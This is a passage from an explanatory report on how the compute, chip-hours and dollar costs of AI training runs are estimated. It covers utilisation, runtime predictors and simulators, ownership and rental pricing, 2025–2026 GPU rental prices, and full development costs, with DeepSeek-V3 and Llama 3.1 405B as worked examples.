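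The peak speed can also mislead, because it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 with the same 16-bit peak. The model's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies 33% utilisation against that peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and against the 8-bit peak utilisation was only about 17%. An estimator can use either figure with the matching peak.

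For pre-training with 16-bit arithmetic, 30 to 40% utilization over the whole run is a reasonable assumption. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would have given an estimate of 27 to 36 million GPU-hours, which includes the disclosed total.

Developers seldom publish a utilisation figure for reinforcement learning, but the way models generate text suggests that it is much lower than in pretraining. Models generate one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters it uses from memory. If each parameter takes two bytes and two operations, a chip generating a single answer performs one operation per byte read, while an H100 needs about 295 to reach its peak speed. Generating 30 answers at once raises the maximum utilisation to about 10%, before counting the extra memory traffic of attention. Answers also differ in length, so chips that finish early may wait for the longest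 one.

Average utilisation depends on how much of the work is generation. As an illustration, generation might run at 10% utilisation and training at 40%. If the model trains on everything it writes, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations and the average is 23%. For the agent described earlier, whose generation took 89% of the operations, the average would be 11%. Each operation would then take, on average, more than three times as many chip-hours as in pre-training, so applying 40% to a whole modern run could substantially underestimate its cost. A developer can raise these percentages by generating more answers at once or by letting training go ahead while slow answers finish.

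### Learning training time from measurements

Before the largest runs spread across thousands of chips, researchers tried to predict training time from the network itself, without assuming a utilisation rate. Training repeats much the same step many times, so a forecaster who can predict how long one step takes can multiply that by the number of steps to estimate the time for the whole run.

Justus and colleagues broke the step down further, into layers. They timed 25,000 random configurations of fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output, and up to 50,000 of convolutional layers, the main component of image-recognition networks at the time. They then trained a small neural network to predict a layer's time from its dimensions, the batch size and other training settings. A version covering several GPUs also used each GPU's memory bandwidth, clock speed and number of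 cores. Finally, they added up the predicted times of all the layers.

The learned predictor's typical error for a convolutional layer ranged from 1.7 milliseconds on the V100, the newest of the six GPUs tested, to 11.9 on the much slower K40. For forward and backward passes on the V100, its error was 3.2 milliseconds, compared with 9.0 for a linear formula that also used the number of operations. This supports the researchers' argument that the number of operations alone doesn't determine time. But when they predicted the V100's times using only measurements from the other five GPUs, the method overestimated them, because none of those GPUs was as fast. They tested only one complete network, the image-recognition model VGG-16, and they gave errors in milliseconds, so it's hard to tell how far off a budget would have been.

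Yu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training*, started from a GPU the user already had. Their tool, Habitat, measures one training step there and converts the time of each operation to another GPU. For most types of operation it uses

$$\frac{T_{\text{to}}}{T_{\text{from}}} = \left(\frac{D_{\text{from}}}{D_{\text{to}}}\right)^{\gamma} \left(\frac{W_{\text{from}}\,C_{\text{from}}}{W_{\text{to}}\,C_{\text{to}}}\right)^{1-\gamma}$$

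where T is the time, D the memory bandwidth, W the number of blocks of work the GPU can run at once and C its clock speed. The subscript "from" marks the GPU that the user has, and "to" marks the one under consideration. The exponent γ runs from 0, for an operation that depends only on the speed of calculation, to 1, for one that depends only on memory. An operation with γ equal to 1 would take 19% less time on a V100, with a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, than on an older P100 with 732, however much faster the V100 calculates.

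The formula assumes that both GPUs run the same low-level program. For convolutions, matrix multiplications and a few other operations, GPU makers supply different programs for different chips, so Habitat uses trained neural networks instead. These operations took up about half of a typical step. Across five networks and all 30 pairings of six GPUs, Habitat's average error was 11.8%. For one image-generating network, converting times by peak speed alone gave errors of 42.5 to 64.9%, while Habitat averaged 10.2%. Errors for individual operations were larger, averaging 18% for those predicted by neural networks and nearly 30% for those predicted by the formula, but many cancelled out or concerned operations that took little time.

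A year later, *DNNAbacus* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reported an average error of 0.9%. The researchers described each network by nine general features, including batch size, parameters and operations, and by a grid that records how often one kind of operation follows another. Automated software then chose among several simple prediction methods. For data, the researchers trained 29 networks and a set of randomly generated ones on small images, using two desktop GPUs. The advantage over Habitat probably comes mostly from an easier test, because the 0.9% is for new settings of networks already in the training data. On five networks that were not in that data, errors reached about 8%.

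In *PreNeT*, Pourali, Boukani and Khazaei (2024) extended the layer method of Justus and colleagues to attention and other parts of transformers. They timed 20,000 random configurations of each layer type on each of seven GPUs, and added each layer's memory requirement and theoretical minimum time to the inputs. On two GPUs held back for testing, errors were 19 to 73% lower than with the older inputs. When they repeated the VGG-16 test, the older method's largest error was 82%. PreNeT's error in that case was 28%, and its smallest error was 4.5%.

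All four methods predict how long a single GPU will take, which is only part of what determines the length of a frontier training run. Yu and colleagues suggested using Habitat to predict computation time and other methods to estimate the time added by communication, but they left pipelines and other complicated ways of splitting a model across GPUs to future work.

### Simulating a run on thousands of chips

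Developers of large models now use simulators, mainly to choose how to divide the work among GPUs before they start using a cluster. Testing every option on real hardware is too expensive. *Charon* estimates that trying only four sizes for each kind of parallelism could take close to a million GPU-hours, about 3% of the total used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

A simulator lists each chip's operations and messages in one training step, estimates how long each takes and arranges them on a timeline that accounts for which ones must wait for others. Wang and colleagues' simulator, SimAI, gets the list by running ordinary training software on a single machine, configured as if it belonged to the full cluster, and skipping the real communication. It takes calculation times from measurements on existing GPUs and simulates the network traffic in detail. Its predictions deviated from real training by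 1.9% on average.

*Charon* simulates training from the model's own code. It times each operation using a stored measurement if one exists. For unfamiliar sizes it can use a learned predictor, and otherwise it calculates how long the arithmetic and the data movement should each take and uses the longer time. In tests on ByteDance's clusters, with up to nearly ten thousand GPUs, its error stayed under 3.74%. Much of the remaining error comes from random delays and congestion in the network, which the simulator doesn't model. *Accelerating Design Space Exploration for LLM Training Systems with Multi-experiment Parallel Simulation* (2025) reports errors below 3.0% on up to 54,000 GPUs.

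The simulations used to be very slow. According to Wang and colleagues, existing tools could take a day to simulate one step of GPT-3 training on 128 GPUs, a step that takes two seconds on real hardware. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) speeds up the network part of the simulation by skipping through periods when traffic is steady. This cut the time for one simulation of a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs from nine hours to five minutes.

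The published errors all come from the simulators' own developers, who tested different hardware, software and models. Dong and colleagues compared two older simulators on the same six configurations of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Calculon, which relies on formulas, had an error of 8.9%, and vTrain, which uses measured times, had an error of 1.9%. Both correctly identified the fastest configuration, so either would have worked for someone who only needed to choose a configuration.

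vTrain's accuracy depended heavily on the measurements it used. Its error on a slightly larger test was 2.1% with ten measurements that varied several ways of dividing the work, compared with 11.8% with six that varied only one. Even with the ten measurements, some parts of the prediction were far off, including exposed communication, which had an error of 136% on the benchmark's measure. That error had little effect on the total in these tests, but it could have more on a cluster where communication takes a larger share of the time.

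A new model design can cause far larger errors. Xi and colleagues tested SimAI on mixture-of-experts models divided into pipeline stages, and its average error was 77.2%. They traced the error to SimAI leaving out idle time between stages and the work of sorting tokens among experts. Xi and colleagues developed a rival system, so they had an interest in showing that SimAI performed poorly, but two of them had also worked on SimAI, so they probably knew how to set it up properly.

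Xi and colleagues also tested *Phantora* (2026), a simulator that reuses the code of real training software and needs only one GPU. For a small model spread over 32 GPUs, its error was 12% in typical cases but rose to 64% with short passages of text. Phantora ignored the time that CPUs spent issuing instructions, which mattered more with short passages because the GPUs had less to do.

Their own system, PrismLLM, avoids many of these modelling problems by running the real program. It uses a small number of GPUs to do the work of a few of the cluster's GPUs at a time, records the timings, and replays the rest of the cluster from those records. On mixture-of-experts models with 235 billion to a trillion parameters, running on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, the average error was 0.58% and the largest 1.98%. It also predicted the step times in the table above to within about 3%. Imitating a cluster of 8,192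 GPUs took 32 machines and less than 80 minutes. At eight GPUs per machine, that is 256 GPUs, or about 3% of the cluster. The paper gives the share as less than 0.4%, but it seems to have divided the number of machines by the number of GPUs.

But the method can't predict the speed of a chip that isn't available yet, because the program has to run on it. A developer ordering hardware before its release has to rely on theory, which is less accurate for complicated operations. In *Charon*'s tests on unfamiliar sizes of FlashAttention-3, a recent version of the attention program, the theoretical estimate was off by 32% and the predictor trained on measurements by 2%. Clusters that mix old and new chips are also hard to predict. Kumar, Temura and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* that the leading simulators assume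 identical chips and network connections throughout.

PrismLLM also assumes that every step involves about the same amount of work. This is mostly true of pre-training but often not of reinforcement learning, where the length of the answers changes as the model learns. Even for pre-training, a prediction of step time leaves out the time a run spends stopped. If failures and restarts take 10% of the time, as in the run the survey describes, a developer that predicts step time to within 1% will still book too few chip-hours unless it allows for these stoppages.

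## Turning chip-hours into money

Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. Renting that much time would cost $46.5 million at $1.50 an hour and $93 million at $3.00. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used that price range for Epoch AI's estimates in March 2026.

Meta trained the model on its own clusters, so it paid no rental fees. Estimating the run's cost to Meta as the owner, from depreciation and electricity, takes more steps.

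### What a run costs on chips the developer owns

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the purchase price of a chip and adds the cost of the equipment around it. It finds that a complete Nvidia server costs 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the eight GPUs inside, and uses 1.64 for chips with no figure of their own. It also assumes that connections between servers make up 19% of the cost of a cluster, which multiplies the price by another 1.23.

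Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a page from a company that rents out GPUs, lists H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000. At $30,000, each chip with its share of the cluster costs

$$30{,}000 \times 1.64 \times 1.23 \approx 60{,}500 \text{ dollars}$$

Meta bought its chips earlier and in very large numbers, so it may have paid a different price.

The next step is depreciation. Cottier and colleagues set no fixed lifetime for a chip. They reasoned that it loses value because newer chips do more work per dollar, and earlier research had put that improvement at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. On this rule a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year, 52% after two and 20% after five. If P is the purchase cost and t the number of years between the chip reaching buyers and the start of the run, the value at the start is

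$$V_0 = P \times 10^{-0.14\,t}$$

The researchers allow 90 days for delivery after a GPU goes on sale. If they don't know when a run started, they estimate the date by subtracting the length of the run, plus 60 days for testing and writing up, from the model's publication date. By these rules, the Llama run began about 1.2 years after H100s reached buyers, when each chip and its share of the cluster were together worth about $41,000.

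The run then bears the value lost during the hours it uses:

$$\text{Hardware cost} \approx V_0 \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8{,}760} \times 0.14 \ln 10$$

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 ln 10 is about 0.32, the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value when the run starts. Treating that rate as constant slightly overstates the loss on long runs. For a run lasting a full year it gives 32% instead of 28%. Llama's hardware cost is

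$$41{,}000 \times \frac{31 \times 10^{6}}{8{,}760} \times 0.322 \approx 47 \text{ million dollars}$$

or about $1.50 per chip-hour.

For electricity, Cottier and colleagues take the rated power of the server and assume that GPU servers draw 75% of it on average. They then add an overhead for cooling and power distribution, which is 10% in the data centres of the largest technology companies and 25% elsewhere. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, so the run used about

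$$1.275 \times 0.75 \times 1.1 \times (31 \times 10^{6}) \approx 33 \text{ million kilowatt-hours}$$

At an assumed industrial price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the Llama run costs $2.6 million, or 5% of a total of about $49 million. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, against 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for networking. For the four models where they also counted staff and experiments, energy was only 2 to 6% of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of the Llama run by only about 5%, though a developer may still struggle to find enough power for a large cluster.

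### How much the assumptions matter

The depreciation rule looks doubtful given some H100 rental prices in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same hourly rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Under the rule, those chips should have lost 48 to 62% of their value over that time.

The depreciation rate has a fairly small effect on the cost of a run. Faster depreciation makes the chips worth less when training starts but makes them lose a larger share of that value during training, and these effects partly cancel. When Cottier and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.14 to 0.10, their estimates fell by 15% on average. Raising it to 0.18 added 10%, and raising it to an extreme value of 0.3 added 30%.

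Company accounts usually spread the purchase price evenly over a fixed number of years. SemiAnalysis mentions six-year schedules, which financial analysts had criticised as too long. Spreading $60,500 over six years gives $1.15 an hour, and spreading it over four gives $1.73. The $1.50 above lies between them.

All these hourly figures are calculated as if the chips were never idle. If a cluster is unused a fifth of the time, each hour of use costs 25% more, and the formula doesn't include that extra cost in any run's total.

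Google's chips, called TPUs, are harder to price because Google doesn't sell them. For each generation, Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs to make and what a GPU of similar performance would sell for, and took the geometric mean. For the TPU v4, the two estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, so they used about $5,200. This wide gap makes cost estimates for Google's models much less certain than those for models trained on Nvidia chips.

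### Why rental prices give higher figures

Cottier and colleagues attribute the roughly twofold gap between their rental and ownership estimates to how large developers get their chips. Most of these developers own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company, and pay less than the public price. The researchers had already tried to account for discounts by using the listed price for a three-year commitment, because they had requested quotes and found that actual prices could be well below list prices.

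Some of the gap probably arises because the ownership figure is too low. It leaves out the building, its staff, interest on loans, hours when nobody rents the chip and the cloud company's profit, all of which a rental price has to cover. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) used company disclosures to price a site that the data centre company IREN is building for Microsoft. Per megawatt, the data centre costs $14 million to $16 million and the GPU servers $29 million. A building outlasts several generations of chips, so one run's share of it is smaller than those figures suggest, but leaving it out still makes owning look too cheap.

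Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against only two models with independently known costs, both of about GPT-3's size:

| Model | Ownership estimate | Rental estimate | Cost from developers' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | about $1.2 million |
| OPT-175B | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | about $2.0 million |

The researchers estimated BLOOM's cost indirectly, as 37% of the project's €3 million grant, because the final run used 37% of the project's energy. For OPT, they multiplied an approximate hourly cost from Meta's training log by the length of the run. Both models cost more than the ownership estimate, and OPT also cost more than the rental estimate. Two small runs are weak evidence about frontier models, but they give no reason to treat the rental estimate as an upper bound.

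A developer that rents should use the price in its contract and count the hours it pays for but doesn't use. An owner can find what a run costs by putting its own invoices into the ownership calculation, but when deciding whether to start the run, it should also consider what else the chips could earn. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour for H100 time, using 31 million hours for training means giving up $85 million in possible rent, though the hardware and electricity cost only $49 million.

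Cottier and colleagues recommend that outside analysts use the ownership method for frontier models wherever the data allow it, and consider rental prices good enough for measuring how fast costs grow. The ownership method makes less sense for companies that own few chips, such as MiniMax, a Chinese developer in Denain and Wu's study that does all its research on rented cloud hardware. For a large owner such as Meta, an analyst who can't see the invoices would do best to give both results, a range of about $50 million to $90 million for Llama.

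These figures don't measure how much money a newcomer needs to begin. At $60,500 each, the 16,000 chips used for Llama would cost about $970 million to buy, roughly 20 times the cost of the run under the ownership method. Cottier and colleagues found the same ratio for GPT-4, with $800 million for the hardware and $40 million for the run.

### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

H100 rental prices fell through most of 2025. Amazon cut its price by about 44% in June, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. By late that year, Amazon and Google were charging about $3 to $4 an hour per chip rented without a commitment, and smaller companies charged $1.49 to $2.99. Many in the industry expected prices to fall further as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips became available.

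Instead, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. Much of the new demand came from people using AI models, especially for coding agents and generating images and video, but it also raised the price of training, which uses the same chips. Memory chips had also become scarce, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, so some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters. Applying the 1.64 server factor to hardware bought in 2026 may therefore underestimate its cost.

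In July CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, raised its prices by about 25% across its range, according to Cape Fear Advisors. By mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These prices would change the cost of the Llama run as follows:

| H100 price | Per hour | 31 million hours |
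|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $53 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $73 million |
| Index of actual rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $85 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $109 million |

The rows come from different surveys, so they show the direction of prices better than the exact rise. The gap between the last two shows why a price taken from a website can be unreliable. SemiAnalysis explains that buyers and sellers negotiate most large rentals privately, and that cloud companies leave their advertised on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, then adjust them when too many or too few chips are in use. In early 2026, many of those prices were for chips that nobody could get. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the companies it asked had sold out.

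The prices AI companies charge their customers are no guide to the price of a chip-hour either. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell sharply during 2026 while GPU rental prices rose. It attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The shortage may now be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus and falling prices late in 2026. If that continues, a budget based on October's prices will be too high. Better price data should make such changes easier to follow. In *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, 吳 (2026) reports that S&P Global's Platts, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, began daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips on 1 December. These cover on-demand rentals and cheaper ones that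 the cloud company can interrupt, but not the contracts of months or years that frontier developers usually sign.

### Long contracts and scarcity

A buyer that commits for longer usually pays less. Cape Fear Advisors compared recent contracts by their price per megawatt of computing capacity per year. SemiAnalysis equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which allows a rough conversion to hourly prices:

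| Commitment | Price per megawatt-year | Approximate price per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| Three years (IREN) | more than $20 million | more than $4.80 |
| Five years (several companies) | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | $2.30 to $4.40 |

A GB300 has more than twice the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, so an estimator can't apply these prices to H100-hours. Besides length, the contracts differ in signing date, chip and the buyer's financial strength, and the companies don't all measure megawatts in the same way. Still, there is a good reason for a discount. Lenders charge less when a financially strong customer has promised to pay for years, and IREN borrowed at about 7% for its Microsoft contract but at 9% for customers with weaker credit.

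The discount can disappear during a shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that, in price expectations compiled by the data company Silicon Data, long contracts were not necessarily cheaper than renting on demand, because some buyers would pay extra to be sure of having chips. Cape Fear Advisors reports, for example, that CoreWeave renewed contracts on some older A100 chips for three years on terms typical of a one-year contract.

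A long contract also saves money only if the developer keeps the chips busy. A developer that pays $2.00 an hour for a year but has work for only nine months pays $2.67 for each hour it uses. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who believe some start-ups have made this mistake. Those start-ups can recover part of the money by subletting, but at a loss if prices have fallen since they signed.

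### How uncertain the final figure is

Meta disclosed its chip-hours, so price is the main unknown in the Llama estimate. In the rental method, raising the hourly price per chip from $1.50 to $3.00 doubles the estimate. In the ownership method, the chip's purchase price matters most, and prices of $25,000 to $35,000 give totals of $42 million to $57 million. The range is much wider when chip-hours are not disclosed. Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range for an ownership estimate at 0.3 to 4 times the central figure for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs.

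Denain and Wu had no chip-hour figures when they estimated what MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had spent on final training runs. They started from each model's operation count and treated utilisation and the hourly price as uncertain. For pre-training they assumed a 10% chance that utilisation was below 15% and a 10% chance that it was above 35%. They also assumed a 10% chance that the price was below $1.50 and a 10% chance that it was above $3.00. They modelled both with log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a scale where doubling and halving are steps of equal size. They then calculated the cost 50,000 times, each time drawing a utilisation and a price at random, along with an operation count for models where that was uncertain.

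For Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same ranges give a cost of $46 million at the best utilisation and lowest price, and $213 million at the worst utilisation and highest price. Utilisation and price are unlikely to both be extreme, so 80% of the random draws fall between about $57 million and $171 million, with a median of $99 million. The median is higher than the $93 million that Meta's disclosed chip-hours would cost at $3.00 each. Denain and Wu chose their utilisation range for the H800, which has slower connections than the H100, and Meta's actual utilisation of about 35% is at the very top of that range.

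In each draw, Denain and Wu applied one utilisation and one price to all the models. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low errors would have cancelled in the company's total, and the total would have looked more certain than it was. Sharing one value makes sense for price, since a company that rents in an expensive year pays more for all its runs. It is less convincing for utilisation, which also depends on each model's design.

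Reinforcement learning is the least certain part of the estimate. Denain and Wu's main text gives a utilisation range of 5 to 20% for it, but their appendix gives 1 to 10%. On the logarithmic scale they use, the midpoints are 10% and about 3%. An operation in reinforcement learning would therefore cost either 2.3 or about 7 times as much as one in pre-training, where utilisation is 23%. For a model with half its operations in reinforcement learning, the choice of range alone changes the estimated cost of the run by a factor of 2.5.

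## Development costs beyond the final training run

The estimate of $50 million to $90 million for Llama 3.1 405B covers only one training run. It excludes the pay of researchers and engineers, the chips used to generate synthetic data (training text written by an existing model), any runs that fail or produce a model too weak to release, and the smaller models that a developer trains to choose the design, data and settings.

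Experiments can be large projects in their own right. Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about a seventh as many as the final training of DeepSeek-V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how many operations it took to develop each. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the number of operations required doubled every year. No single developer does all of this work, since each can adopt methods that others have published, but a developer that wants to be first with a new method has to run the experiments itself.

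### The full cost of four older models

Cottier and colleagues made the first detailed estimates of development costs for GPT-3, Gemini Ultra (Google's largest model of 2023) and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They also covered GPT-4. None of the developers had published a full record of its experiments, so the researchers took the compute of each final run and multiplied it by a factor. They had four pieces of evidence for the size of that factor:

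| Evidence | Total compute divided by final-run compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, counting only the smaller versions that OpenAI published | at least 1.14 |
| Meta's AI computing in general | 1.5 |
| OPT-175B, from its developers' own estimate | about 2 |
| BLOOM, counting its smaller versions | 2.7 |

The researchers chose a median of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 4. The top of the range allows for several large experiments before the final run, which they thought plausible but had not seen documented.

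To estimate staff costs, the researchers started with the number of people credited on each model's paper. They assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model, with a 90% range of 5 to 80%, and that a full-time researcher or engineer cost $330,000 a year, including company shares. GPT-4's paper credits 284 people, so its staff cost about $19 million a year under the central assumptions. This method works badly when a paper credits everyone who helped a little. Gemini Ultra's paper lists 941 contributors, and the researchers suspected that their staff estimate was too high even after assuming that many of them contributed very little.

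Staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost of the four models, computing hardware for 47–64%, and energy for the small remainder. Gemini Ultra had the highest percentage for staff, partly because Google pays relatively little for its own chips. Excluding employees' equity, which is hard to value at a start-up, lowers the staff portion to 19–33%.

The hardware used throughout GPT-4's development cost about $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. If hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total, GPT-4 cost roughly $140 million to $190 million to develop, or 3.5 to 5 times the $40 million cost of its final training run. These totals exclude the cost of buying training data and the cost of the data centre building.

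### How much research spending goes into final runs

Denain and Wu instead started with a company's total spending on research compute and estimated how much of it the final training runs could account for. They could do this for two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, because the companies' listing documents disclosed that spending. Epoch AI had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

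| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Research compute divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The listing documents give spending by period and don't divide it among models, so Denain and Wu had to decide which models each period's spending had paid for. Because a company spends most of the money for a model before releasing it, they assumed that releases lag spending by one quarter. They compared MiniMax's spending with the models it released in calendar 2025, and Z.ai's with those it released between October 2024 and September 2025. They then priced each model's operations with the formula used for rented chips. Where a company had released both a base model and a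 fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

The assumed gap matters because spending was growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's compute spending triples every year, which is about 32% growth each quarter. If the true gap were two quarters, OpenAI's share would rise from 9.6% to about 12.6%.

Other errors are larger. Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't disclose enough to pin down that model's compute, so Denain and Wu put its cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute, though $18 million is more than half of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies. Leaving out all the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%,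 with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%. Adding back Hailuo 02 at $5 million or $51 million raises it to about 16% or 48%, so uncertainty about this one model can change MiniMax's multiple from about 6 to 2.

Denain and Wu acknowledge that 12.2% is too low an estimate for MiniMax's other models, because they removed the Hailuo models' final runs but couldn't remove the experiments that led to them. The estimated share for Z.ai's final runs is probably too high. Z.ai's documents cover fees paid to outside computing companies, but it also owns and leases some equipment. If it used that equipment for research, it spent more on research than the estimate assumes, and final runs made up a smaller share.

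A share of spending also differs from a share of operations. Chips used for experiments spend more time idle, because jobs fail, researchers stop to fix errors and there are gaps between runs. Suppose final runs take 10% of the money and reach 35% utilisation, while everything else reaches 15%. Final runs then perform

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.35}{0.10 \times 0.35 + 0.90 \times 0.15} \approx 21\%$$

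of the operations, twice their share of the spending. Someone who knows a company's total research operations and takes a tenth of them would, in this example, underestimate the final runs by half. The effect would be weaker for models with a lot of reinforcement learning, which has low utilisation even in a final run.

The multiples of 4 to 10 in the table cover more than the 2.2 of Cottier and colleagues, which is for the compute used to develop one model. A company's annual research bill also includes early work on later models, ideas that never reach any model and models it decides not to release. The 2.2 also comes from projects of 2020 to 2022, and developers may experiment more now. Only MiniMax's share fits the prediction that followers should need fewer experiments if they can copy what the leaders found.

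### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

Mistaking the cost of a final training run for the cost of a whole research programme had its greatest public effect with DeepSeek-V3. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" of December 2024 reports 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800. Pre-training took 2.664 million of these, extending the model's context took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The company assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. The same passage states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

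A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and people repeated the cost figure without its qualification. Commentators compared it with the billions of dollars that American companies were spending on AI as a whole. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that month in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and H800, and valued them at around $1 billion. By that measure, DeepSeek's company-wide spending was not vastly different from that of American developers. To compare single models, he disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing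 for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but the distinction between a company's spending and the cost of one training run still holds.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, published the same month, SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and that the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as research.

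Both figures could be right, because the $5.6 million is the rental value of one run and the $1.6 billion is the purchase price of a whole fleet that serves several purposes over several years. The GPU-hours are believable, since they imply a utilisation of 33%, which is normal for pre-training. A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million GPU-hours a year, of which the final run would have used 0.6%. Charging the entire fleet to V3 is therefore as unreasonable as leaving out the cost of experiments.

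The cost of developing V3 probably lies between the two. If its final run made up the same share of research compute as at the three companies above, the research compute would cost $25 million to $58 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries. This is a rough guess, because DeepSeek's paper gives no figure for the experiments and the company may not resemble the other three.

DeepSeek's cost figure for R1 is also misleadingly small. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of training V3.

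### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute. The company chose compute partly because it considers it one of the easiest inputs to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and research led by AI systems used about 12%.

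Those two figures don't help much in estimating development costs. They may overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research, and neither separates experiments from final runs. A single week is also too short a period to measure, because the split can change overnight when a large run starts or finishes. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such measures. If they also checked a yearly figure for final runs, it would be far better evidence than matching a company's accounts to its release dates.

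Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The filing is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, which a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. More than half of the money went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute in six months, nearly as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2024.

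Final runs probably account for a small part of that sum. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, pre-training with 10²⁶ operations on H100s would cost about $260 million. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer operations than that. Three runs of that size would cost $780 million, less than a fifth of the research bill. The real figure could be considerably higher, because reinforcement learning costs more per operation and Anthropic uses several kinds of chip.

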